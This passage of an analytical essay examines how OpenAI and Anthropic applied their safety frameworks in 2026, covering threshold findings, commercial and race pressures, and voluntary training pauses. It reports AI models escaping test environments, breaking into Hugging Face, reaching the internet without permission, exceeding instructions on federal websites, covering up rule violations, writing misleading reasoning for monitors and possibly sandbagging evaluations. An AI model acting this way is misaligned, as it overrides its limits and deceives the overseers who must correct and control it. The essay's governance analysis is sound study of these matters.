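METR read the unredacted report and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. According to Zinner, METR calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied a 1.97-fold speedup in progress, just under the doubling that defines the threshold. METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by July 15, the last day the report covered, but most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking it had not.

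That gap is much smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement. METR's later investigation, which covered the autumn, put the plausible range at 1.3 to 3. Whether the threshold was reached also depends on which earlier period is the baseline, because the present pace must be twice the fastest pace Anthropic sustained without much help from AI. Progress had already sped up in 2025, and Anthropic was fairly confident that this had causes other than AI.

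The same measurements can put the company on either side of the threshold, depending on a judgment about what caused the 2025 speed-up. Suppose, for illustration, that progress ran at 100 units a year before 2025, 130 in 2025 and 230 now. If AI caused the 2025 rise, that year does not count as a baseline, and the current pace is 2.3 times the earlier baseline of 100. If more staff and computing power caused it, and a year is long enough to count, the baseline is 130 and the current pace is 1.77 times that.

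In July, Anthropic changed the threshold so that steady or slowing progress would not meet it. That same month, METR thought the company might already have crossed the threshold.

### How Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, and its view of the threshold changed between versions of its prospectus. The table is based on Zinner's account.

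| Date in 2026 | Document | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August 14 | Risk report | The speed-up is below a factor of two |
| October 26 | Prospectus | Anthropic may not notice a significant acceleration until after it has happened |
| November 2 | First amendment | It has failed to notice one in time before, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR's review of the August report | The private figures imply a factor of 1.97 |
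| November 9 | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model does not meet the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| November 10 | Second amendment | Anthropic has met the threshold |

The last two entries are compatible because Anthropic assessed a single model on November 9, while the next day it based its finding on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It said the finding did not rest on what it had observed from current models. It also removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

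Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its safety policy page. The finding appeared first in the prospectus, possibly because companies can be sued for misleading investors there. A safety framework carries no comparable duty to investors unless a company repeats its contents in a prospectus.

Using forecasts let Anthropic act earlier but made the finding harder to check. METR could examine the data behind the figure of 1.97, but Anthropic did not say in the prospectus which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Its forecasts for future models were also among the material it had redacted from METR's wider assessment. Zinner complains that readers have the conclusion without enough of the evidence to judge it.

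Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) was more positive about the company's openness. Mowshowitz had been skeptical of the reports but came to value them because Anthropic disclosed alarming information it could have withheld. The August report left Mowshowitz moderately more positive overall, assuming the company had not left out the worst of it. METR's finding that the public version understated the acceleration is a reason to be careful with that assumption.

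### What followed under Anthropic's policy

The finding did not trigger an automatic pause. Anthropic said that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", and that more reports would follow. To deal with automated research, its policy calls for measures including closer records of how it develops AI, ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether its models are aligned. Anthropic had warned in the prospectus that it might lose sight of some of its own processes as Claude took over more of the work, and the records are meant to help with that. The company had already planned most of these measures, and the policy does not require research to stop if they fall behind.

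Delay was still possible under the appendix on competitors if Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor was close. The appendix also required that the company have a model at this threshold or be about to have one. The November 10 finding seems to meet that condition, since it concerned models that Anthropic expected to build. The remaining question was how far behind Anthropic its competitors were.

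One piece of evidence on that question came from OpenAI's system card, which classified Astra as below even OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement. A model reaches that threshold when it helps every researcher as much as a skilled mid-career engineer would. Taken at face value, this suggests that Anthropic was well ahead, but the card describes a finished model and has little information about the ones OpenAI was training. The two companies also define acceleration differently. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement includes a fivefold speed-up compared with 2024, sustained for several months, while Anthropic's requires a doubling. Anthropic could therefore reasonably conclude that it lacked clear evidence of a lead and that the duty to delay did not apply, though a cautious company could have treated the same evidence as a reason to wait.

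### Discretion in measurement

Both companies declared a threshold met when the evidence would have let them wait. OpenAI could have cited the fact that Irregular had not seen a fully hardened target compromised, and Anthropic could have relied on its view that no current model qualified. In February, when Anthropic's policy still tied its higher thresholds for automated research to a possible pause, the company had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a lower one. This contrast fits Karnofsky's argument that people assess danger more honestly when their answer does not automatically stop the company. But the models had also improved a great deal by the autumn, which may have made the later findings harder to avoid.

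OpenAI's rule did have a severe consequence on paper, and the company still made the finding. This may have been easier because OpenAI announced at the same time that its safeguards were sufficient. Staff have less reason to fear a halt that their own company can end by approving a set of safeguards than one that depends on a standard they cannot meet.

Measurement leaves a company more discretion when it decides that a model has not reached a threshold, because the model may be able to hide an ability. After experiments on deliberate underperformance, OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra underperforming covertly. This does not weaken the cybersecurity finding, because Astra demonstrated the ability and a model cannot fake a working attack on a browser. It matters more for the findings that Astra was below Critical in biology and below High in self-improvement.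 OpenAI saw no sign that Astra was holding back on those tests without being told to, but its monitors were not good enough to rule this out.

The company also chooses the tests and the scores that count as a warning. For biology at the Critical level, OpenAI introduced three new tests with Astra and retired two old ones. It acknowledged that thresholds for the new tests were difficult to set, and based them partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored below all of these thresholds. OpenAI had good reasons to replace the old tests. In one of the old tests, some versions of the model had worked out how many correct answers to look for from the name of a software setting. Still, a threshold that sounds fixed in the framework can depend on a test and a score that the company chose shortly before the decision.

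### Discretion over safeguards

A rule that fixes what happens at a threshold still leaves the developer discretion if it ends with a standard that the developer interprets. OpenAI's instruction to halt was strict, but the condition for continuing was that safeguards be sufficient. In Kaplow's terms, that condition was a standard, because OpenAI decided what counted as sufficient after it had seen the model. Anthropic's duty to delay works in much the same way, since it lasts until the company can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

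Writing the safeguards down in 2025 would have reduced this freedom, but the list would probably have been poor. Some of the most important requirements for Astra came from weaknesses that OpenAI discovered only when another model broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI might have met every item on an earlier list and still left those weaknesses in place. It could instead have committed to a procedure in advance, for example by promising to publish its Critical standard some weeks before applying it, or to let an outside body decide whether Astra met it.

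By August 2026 OpenAI knew enough to write at least one precise rule. Under its new monitoring system, the most serious type of alert pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Staff still have to judge what counts as a false alarm. The framework sets no similar deadline for deciding whether a model is Critical or whether its safeguards are good enough.

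## How commercial pressure changes leaders' judgment

The leaders who decide whether a safeguard is sufficient also have to pay for computing power, keep their staff and stay ahead of competitors. Under these pressures, they may place more value on a longer lead and more readily accept a reassuring interpretation of unclear evidence.

### Fear of losing the lead

Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and left the industry. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure on it, but Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that he did not call it fake. Coxon argued that researchers who clearly see the dangers keep working because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop.

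This belief is hard to test from inside a company, since nobody can observe what a rival would have done if the company had stopped. It also supports the same decision at every company that holds it, so each can point to the others' decisions as proof that the belief was right.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's October 2026 prospectus to mean that the core of its business plan is to have AI help build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Anthropic will accept outside evaluators unilaterally, but it wants any wider slowdown to cover the whole industry. Its leaders can see from sales how close the competition is. Revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, but Mowshowitz still thinks Anthropic struggled in those months compared with OpenAI.

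### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled the fear of losing mathematically. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

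A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity, and it measures how much a team minds losing. When e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster. Abandoning all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which makes less difference to who wins when µ, the upper limit on a team's capability, is large.

In equilibrium, where no team gains by changing its choice alone, safety depends on what the teams know:

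- If they know nobody's capability, including their own, every team chooses s = µ/(en).
- If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1).
- If everyone knows every capability, the winner chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead in capability over the second team.

Where a formula gives more than 1, the team chooses complete safety.

If two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2 know nothing, both choose full safety (s = 1). A team that reduced its safety by a small amount ε would raise its chance of winning by ε/2. Winning is worth 1 more to it than losing, so it would gain ε/2 on average. But it would have won half the time anyway, and the added risk of disaster in those cases would lower its average payoff by ε/2. The two effects cancel, so neither team has a reason to reduce its safety.

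If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of x/2, so a weaker team takes more risk to compensate. If both capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead. If it took any more precautions, the second team would find it worthwhile to overtake it. The table gives the chance of disaster for two examples and the average over all possible pairs.

| Capabilities | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
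|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.2 | 0% | 25% | 70% |
| 1.8 and 0.5 | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Average | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Learning about a rival's progress can therefore raise the risk, because a leader who discovers that the rival is close has to cut corners to stay ahead. For some values of e and µ, however, more information lowers the risk. With e = 0.5 and µ = 1, the risk is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when everything is public. In the model, the risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about any team's capability, but companies can hardly return to that state when anyone can test their released models. More competitors usually raise the risk. With five teams and the original values, it is 60% if they know nothing and about 67% if they know either their own capability or everyone's.

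The result concerns knowledge of capabilities only. Knowing about each other's safeguards might instead help companies to trust one another, which the model does not cover. Several assumptions drive its results:

- One winner takes everything, and only the winner's safety matters. If several companies can cause a disaster, the risk also depends on the ones that lose.
- Giving up safety always buys speed. In practice, customers want reliable products, so some safety work helps a company compete.
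- Teams judge the risk correctly and suffer fully from a disaster. Leaders who underestimate the danger, or whose company would escape part of the harm, would cut more corners than the model predicts.
- Each team chooses once, so nobody learns from small accidents.
- The teams cannot make agreements or bind themselves, and no government steps in.

We can relax the last assumption to see what a binding rule might do. Suppose the capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2, both teams know this, and the stronger team publicly binds itself to complete safety, which lowers its score to 0.5. The weaker team can now win with a safety level just under 0.7. The team that adopted the rule loses the race, but the chance of disaster falls from 70% to about 30%.

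If the weaker team takes no precautions because it ignores the danger, however, the rule makes disaster more likely. Without the rule, the stronger team can win with a safety level just under 0.3, which leaves about a 70% chance of disaster. With the rule, the reckless team wins and disaster is certain. The case for binding oneself alone therefore depends on whether rivals also fear disaster. Anthropic's argument that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace assumes that rivals are more like the reckless team.

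### Investors and money already promised

Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026, and had gone public by late November. The law requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests against its public mission. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board. Outside investors therefore can't vote the leaders out for being too careful. But they can sell their shares, which lowers the value of employees' pay and makes raising money more expensive. OpenAI may soon face the same pressure. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*, expects it to list in 2027.

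A listing can also encourage candor: Anthropic's finding that it had met its threshold for automated research first appeared in its prospectus.

Anthropic's bills may put more pressure on its leaders than its shareholders do. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that the company has agreed to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, and that leases on chips could bring the total to $750 billion. It must pay much of this even if its customers use little. $475 billion is almost 15 years of revenue at the rate of sales in the first half of 2026, or about seven years at the third quarter's rate. Most customers pay by use, and many can leave with little or no notice. Anthropic told investors that it "must grow [its] customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

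Spending commitments affect a company's decisions about safety in a way that money already spent should not, since that money can't be recovered. Suppose a new model would bring in $4 billion a quarter and use $2 billion of computing power, roughly the ratio Anthropic reports between revenue and computing costs. If the company pays only for the computing power it uses, delaying the model by a quarter costs it $2 billion. If it owes the $2 billion anyway and has no other use for the computers, the delay costs $4 billion. Long-term contracts therefore make a pause more expensive and act as a precommitment to keep growing.

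Anthropic could probably still afford to hold back a new model, partly because it could keep selling its old ones. Mowshowitz puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, but also finds that it still has $131 billion of the $141 billion it has raised, and that it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. Anthropic has tried to make its income more predictable by offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments. By June 2026, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, far less than Anthropic's own computing commitments.

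### Staff shares

AI companies pay many employees partly in shares. An employee with $2 million in shares loses $200,000 if a delay lowers the share price by 10%, while everyone in the world benefits from a safer model. Employees who dislike a decision can threaten to leave together, as most of OpenAI's employees did in 2023 after the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive.

There is little direct evidence that share ownership has changed anyone's judgment about safety. The loudest warnings of 2026 came from current and recent employees, many of whom presumably had a financial reason to stay quiet. A stock-market listing might make such warnings more common, because people who can sell their shares can more easily afford to resign.

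### Treating past luck as proof of safety

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years and explained why in an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that he had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. He criticized the company's reliance on "iterative deployment", in which it releases a system and strengthens the safeguards when problems appear. In a passage quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, but that the failures that come with this approach have higher stakes as the models improve.

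A record of 12 launches without a catastrophe is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If each launch had a 5% chance of causing one, a company would still have a 54% chance of completing all 12 without one. Even at 22% per launch, about one company in 20 would. The record is also a poor guide to the next launch, because the earlier models were less capable.

Iterative deployment helps because users find flaws that a developer's own tests miss. It works when failures are small enough to learn from. For example, OpenAI tightened its security after one of its models broke into Hugging Face. But success in fixing small problems is not evidence that large ones will also be fixable.

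### Practices that gave way

One of the best-documented cases before 2025 is that of OpenAI's Superalignment team, created in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI much more capable than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Fortune (2024) reported the following May, citing six people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never kept this promise and that the company's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, even though the team's total never came close to 20%. By then OpenAI had disbanded the team, and both of the team's leaders had resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024).

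OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz's request for comment but later said it was still upholding the commitment. People who had followed the announcement objected that OpenAI was now applying the pledge to safety work in general rather than to this team. One source also complained that nobody had settled whether the pledge meant 20% a year for four years or 5% a year. Because the 20% referred to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, even full compliance would have given safety a shrinking share as the company grew. According to Tech Brew, a 2026 New Yorker investigation put the team's actual share at 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

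In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023. One current tester, quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, called the shorter schedule "reckless". OpenAI answered that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Windows Central took the report as support for Leike's complaint. The report is consistent with the complaint, but faster tools would also shorten testing, and the number of days alone is not enough to tell how much the testers missed.

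OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that same month without a system card, the safety report that usually accompanies its models. The company said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and did not need one. Google had released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published a safety document about three weeks later. Google described experimental releases as a way to gather feedback before a full launch.

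The company did not admit to breaking a commitment in any of these cases. The disputes over the pledge and the missing reports depended on what terms such as "this effort", "frontier" or "release" covered. The people who made the promises also decided what the terms meant, much as OpenAI later decided what would "sufficiently minimize" the risk from Astra.

### What staff said in 2026

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, some of these models had been difficult or impossible to contain, and some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could solve these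 problems, while others wanted training of new models to stop. Employees with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. It also said that it may hold back even if that hurts the company, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Its point about internal models is reasonable, because a company that stops selling its best model but uses it to speed up research may stay just as far ahead.

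Coxon and Robinson voiced similar concerns on the record. Coxon had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for caring more about safety, according to Philbrick (2026), and concluded that neither company was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, the safety researcher who had defended the clarity of Anthropic's pause promise in 2023, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. Hubinger, who now leads the company's alignment science, said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Hubinger was judging the state of the research and did not accuse the company's leaders of putting money first.

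Robinson's criticism bears more directly on the choice between rules and discretion. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) summarizes the problem as the company's culture rather than a missing rule. Robinson said his former colleagues were smart, hardworking and tried to make good choices, but argued that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear plants, where layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. OpenAI said it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

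### Whether pressure decides the outcome

Most of this evidence shows that leaders are under pressure, not that the pressure determines what they do. The employees who spoke to Axios were mostly describing a decision they feared, about models that were still unreleased. Worried employees are also more likely than satisfied ones to talk to a reporter or resign. And some decisions went against commercial pressure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, notes that OpenAI shelved the launch of a new Astra model in the week of Robinson's essay, after the model failed the company's own safety tests.

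The testimony of anxious employees is weak evidence that commercial pressure decides such cases, because anxiety is also common where leaders mostly resist the pressure. Suppose, using invented percentages, that the two possibilities start out equally likely, and that anxious employees would speak up 90% of the time if pressure decides and 70% of the time if leaders mostly resist it. Their testimony would then raise the probability that pressure decides from 50% to only 56%. Records showing that leaders overruled their safety staff just before a rival's launch would be stronger evidence, because this would be uncommon among leaders who mostly resist pressure. If it would happen 60% of the time when pressure decides and 10% of the time when it does not, the records would raise the probability from 50% to 86%.

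Even if commercial pressure does determine leaders' decisions, that is an argument against discretion only if rules withstand pressure better. The public pledge of 20% of computing power did not hold, and neither did Anthropic's promise to pause. OpenAI's rule itself allows for competition, through its clause on rivals. A precise rule does make a lapse easier to see, but the 20% pledge was less precise than it sounded.

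Records of individual decisions would be more informative than further testimony:

| Evidence | If leaders mostly resist pressure | If pressure decides |
|---|---|---|
| Final decisions compared with safety staff's advice | Leaders depart from the advice in both directions | Leaders depart from it mainly to move faster |
| Time spent on testing | It depends on how dangerous and unfamiliar the model is | It shrinks when a rival is about to release |
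| Borderline findings, checked later | Reassuring and alarming findings prove wrong about equally often | Reassuring findings prove wrong much more often |
| Decisions when money is short | They look like decisions made when money is plentiful | They are more permissive |

Drechsel's study of political pressure on the Federal Reserve relied on archival records. AI companies hold comparable records, including the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations at OpenAI and the dates of tests and launches. METR has already examined confidential data at Anthropic. But a single company makes few launch decisions. If pressure doubled the chance that leaders overrule their safety staff from 10% to 20%, the expected number of times they did so over 12 launches would rise only from 1.2 to 2.4, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Investigators would have to combine records from several companies,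 or reconstruct individual decisions in enough detail to see what changed leaders' minds.

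## Pauses and delays that no rule required

In 2026 the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic several times held back a model, or stopped training one, when no written rule clearly required it. These decisions are the best evidence for discretion, because the leaders had commercial reasons to go ahead. But a rule may have influenced some decisions even where the company presented the choice as its own.

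### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but decided not to release it generally. In the model's system card, Anthropic attributes this decision to the model's "striking leap" on many benchmarks over Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model. The main worry was hacking. According to *Overview*, a summary of the card, the model solved every challenge in Cybench, a test of hacking skill. It also behaved better than its predecessors, and its rate of destructive actions in tests fell to 0.8%, from 25% two generations earlier. But early versions had escaped their test environments and covered up rule violations, and Anthropic argued that a more capable model does more harm on the rare occasions when it misbehaves.

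The Responsible Scaling Policy did not require Anthropic to hold the model back. *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, a second set of notes on the card, attributes the decision to a separate judgment about cyber risk. In February Anthropic had dropped the policy's promise to keep studying cyberattacks, so two months later its leaders used their discretion on a danger that the rule had largely left out. This counts in favor of discretion and also against the rule, since a policy on catastrophic risk has a serious gap if it permits the release of a model that its developer considers too dangerous to sell.

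Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later said that the company first had models of this class in February and made them generally available in June, once it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only a small group of partners working on cyber defense could use them before then. Amodei estimated that Anthropic gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting. The delay was probably shorter than four months, because Anthropic would have spent some of that time testing the model anyway, and only about two months passed between the April announcement and the release.

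The delay gave defenders a temporary head start. By October, Anthropic was saying that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

### OpenAI's pauses in July and September

OpenAI stopped some of its training in July, after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. OpenAI immediately stopped its strongest models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a limited way of running code, then reviewed the remaining work piece by piece to decide what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It delayed its largest planned run longer, while smaller runs provided more evidence that the safeguards worked and the models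 behaved as intended.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for a halt to development only at the Critical level, and OpenAI did not suspect that Astra had reached that level until August. Even if the break-in exposed a failure of the safeguards the framework requires for High models, and OpenAI had to repair them, the framework did not require it to stop training during the repairs. OpenAI also said it needed an approach that went beyond the framework. From August 7, the July measures overlapped with the slowdown of Astra, so the framework may have helped prolong the hold on the largest run.

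Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, appealed to an older and vaguer promise. In a post that Axios quotes, he wrote that the company had always said it would act "if we felt" that capabilities were outstripping safety and alignment. This wording gives the company's leaders full discretion over when to act.

OpenAI said the new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the break-in had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The total cost is unknown, and the lost research time may well have cost more than the computing power.

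OpenAI seems to have begun the second pause in response to evidence from inside the company, before the public heard about either of the problems linked to it. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI announced the pause on September 25, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer. That timing made the pause look like a reaction to bad publicity, but OpenAI had evidently stopped training several days earlier. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the restart to October 1, after 11 days, so the pause began around September 20. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, also attributes the pause to a different problem, an internal model that got around security measures and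 reached the internet without permission. OpenAI may already have known when it stopped training, however, that the disclosure about federal websites was coming.

September is a less clear case, because a rule may have applied. OpenAI had classified Astra as Critical on September 1 and judged its safeguards sufficient. If a model as capable as Astra then got past those safeguards, the framework arguably required a halt again. OpenAI's public condition for resuming was simpler: it would restart "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It expected to pause again as new problems emerged.

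OpenAI decided that it had met this condition six days after stating it. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company had tightened security and barred internet access. It announced the restart on October 23, so for about three weeks outsiders could not have known that the pause was over.

Between the announcement of the pause and the restart, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorized behavior. The delay is better evidence of careful discretion than either training pause, because staff objected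 before the model reached customers and the leadership listened. Lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down at the time, but President Trump had told reporters a few days earlier that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

### Anthropic's delay in November

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic was slowing down. His essay describes two measures, a delay in training and a pause in releases, and news reports differed in which one they described. In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Ortutay (2026) reported the delay. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reported the pause.

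The first measure concerns pretraining, the long initial stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The second measure is a pause in the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic improves the classifiers that detect misuse. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some launches had already been delayed as a result. Neither measure stops Anthropic from continuing to train models it has already pretrained.

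Anthropic's leaders had concluded that the next generation of models needed better alignment and better protection against theft than the company could then provide. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay. But in August, according to Axios, the company's position had been that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report.

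The Responsible Scaling Policy probably did not require the delay. Anthropic had announced on November 10 that it met the policy's threshold for automated AI research, but the duty to delay at that threshold depends mainly on clear evidence that no competitor is close. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so it is hard to argue that the duty applied.

Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. The company had also moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

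One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and been about to spend the next six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that the company has begun working with outside evaluators placed inside it, who are meant to have access like that of employees. They could also find out whether a training run had been ready to start in November.

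### The 14-day wait

Lotz reports that Amodei also announced that when Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it to help develop more capable successors. The wait gives staff time to study the model before it can influence those successors, for instance by manipulating their training.

Here leaders used their discretion to make a small rule. Before they had the next model, they set the wait at 14 days, so they won't have to decide how long to wait while a powerful new research assistant sits idle. It's also easier to count 14 days than to judge whether a safeguard is adequate.

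Someone still has to interpret the rule by deciding which models advance the frontier, when training has finished, and which research is aimed at improving future models. For example, a new model that fixes faults in the software researchers use for all their work may speed up the development of its successor, even if no one assigned it to that task. Amodei calls the wait an experiment that may grow longer, but a company that adopts a rule voluntarily can also shorten the wait.

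A 14-day wait is a modest burden. A company that trained four such models a year would go without its newest model's help for 56 days in total, and could use the previous model in the meantime. The benefit may also be modest. OpenAI took 27 days to go from its first warning about Astra to releasing it with safeguards it considered sufficient, and 14 days would have covered only about half of that work. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei wants a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

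### How short the pauses were

A two-week pause is significant for a company whose rivals are a few months behind, but it leaves little time to solve a hard research problem. For each pause, the third column of the table shows how much the length of tasks AI models can handle would increase over the same period, based on METR's estimate that this length doubles every 3.6 months. That is roughly how far a rival on the trend could advance while the company waited.

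| Decision | Length | Increase in task length at METR's pace | What came before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos-class models | About 4 months | 2.2 times | The company's own tests |
| OpenAI's July pause | 2 weeks, longer for the largest run | 1.09 times | The break-in at Hugging Face |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | 1.07 times | A model reaching the internet without permission |
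| Anthropic delays pretraining | At least 6 weeks | 1.3 times | No incident, according to Amodei |

A short pause can be the right length if the problem is a leaky test environment that engineers can fix in two weeks. It is doubtful that a company would voluntarily pause long enough to fix a problem that would take a year. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post defends Anthropic by arguing that a company trying to build AI safely before someone else builds it unsafely should move neither too fast nor more slowly than everyone else. That strategy is coherent, but it rules out any voluntary delay long enough to make the company fall behind. The same commenter notes that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about six weeks that autumn, so Anthropic may have lost little ground to its main rival by delaying.

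The room for delay may also shrink. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), CA23 argues that Anthropic's real plan is to race to the most capable AI it can control and then use its lead for alignment research, and expects that lead to be less than a month. If so, leaders who care about staying in front would be unwilling to accept even another six-week pause when they most needed one.

### Pressure from outside

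Both of OpenAI's training pauses followed security failures, as did some of Anthropic's. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic temporarily stopped some training and cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. More than 1,100 employees of four leading AI developers signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help create a way to slow development if necessary. According to Fortune (2026), some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. Roon, a popular commentator, welcomed the pauses but added, "Next time let's do it proactively".

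Roon's point matters for the choice between rules and discretion because a simple rule could require a company to stop after its model has broken into another firm, which hardly takes wise leaders. Discretion is supposed to be more useful before an accident, when the signs are ambiguous and no rule describes them. The hold on Mythos, the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's November delay are therefore better evidence for discretion than OpenAI's training pauses.

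Even those decisions were made under some outside pressure. Nolan describes mounting criticism of Anthropic before the November announcement. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company, more than 100 protesters had gathered at its headquarters on the day it went public, and a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that it was not a safe AI lab. The pressure doesn't make the delay less useful, but if leaders hold back because people are watching, they may not do so when nobody outside can see their decisions.

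Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after Amodei announced the delay, the company's first major public decision about a model since its listing. One morning's rise is weak evidence that the delay was good public relations and required no sacrifice from the leaders, because Amodei announced several things at once and unconfirmed rumors of a code-breaking breakthrough at Anthropic had been circulating over the weekend. It is also weak evidence about his motive, since he could not have been sure beforehand that the shares would rise. If investors come to reward caution, leaders will find it easier to delay a model publicly, but they would get no such reward for holding one back quietly.

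In each case the company also chose its own end point. Its leaders judged for themselves whether they had met standards such as "confident", "satisfied" and "the bar". A company may not know in advance what repairs it will need, as OpenAI didn't in July, but it can publish its fixes before it restarts. In September OpenAI published the news three weeks after restarting.

### Amodei's defense of Anthropic's record

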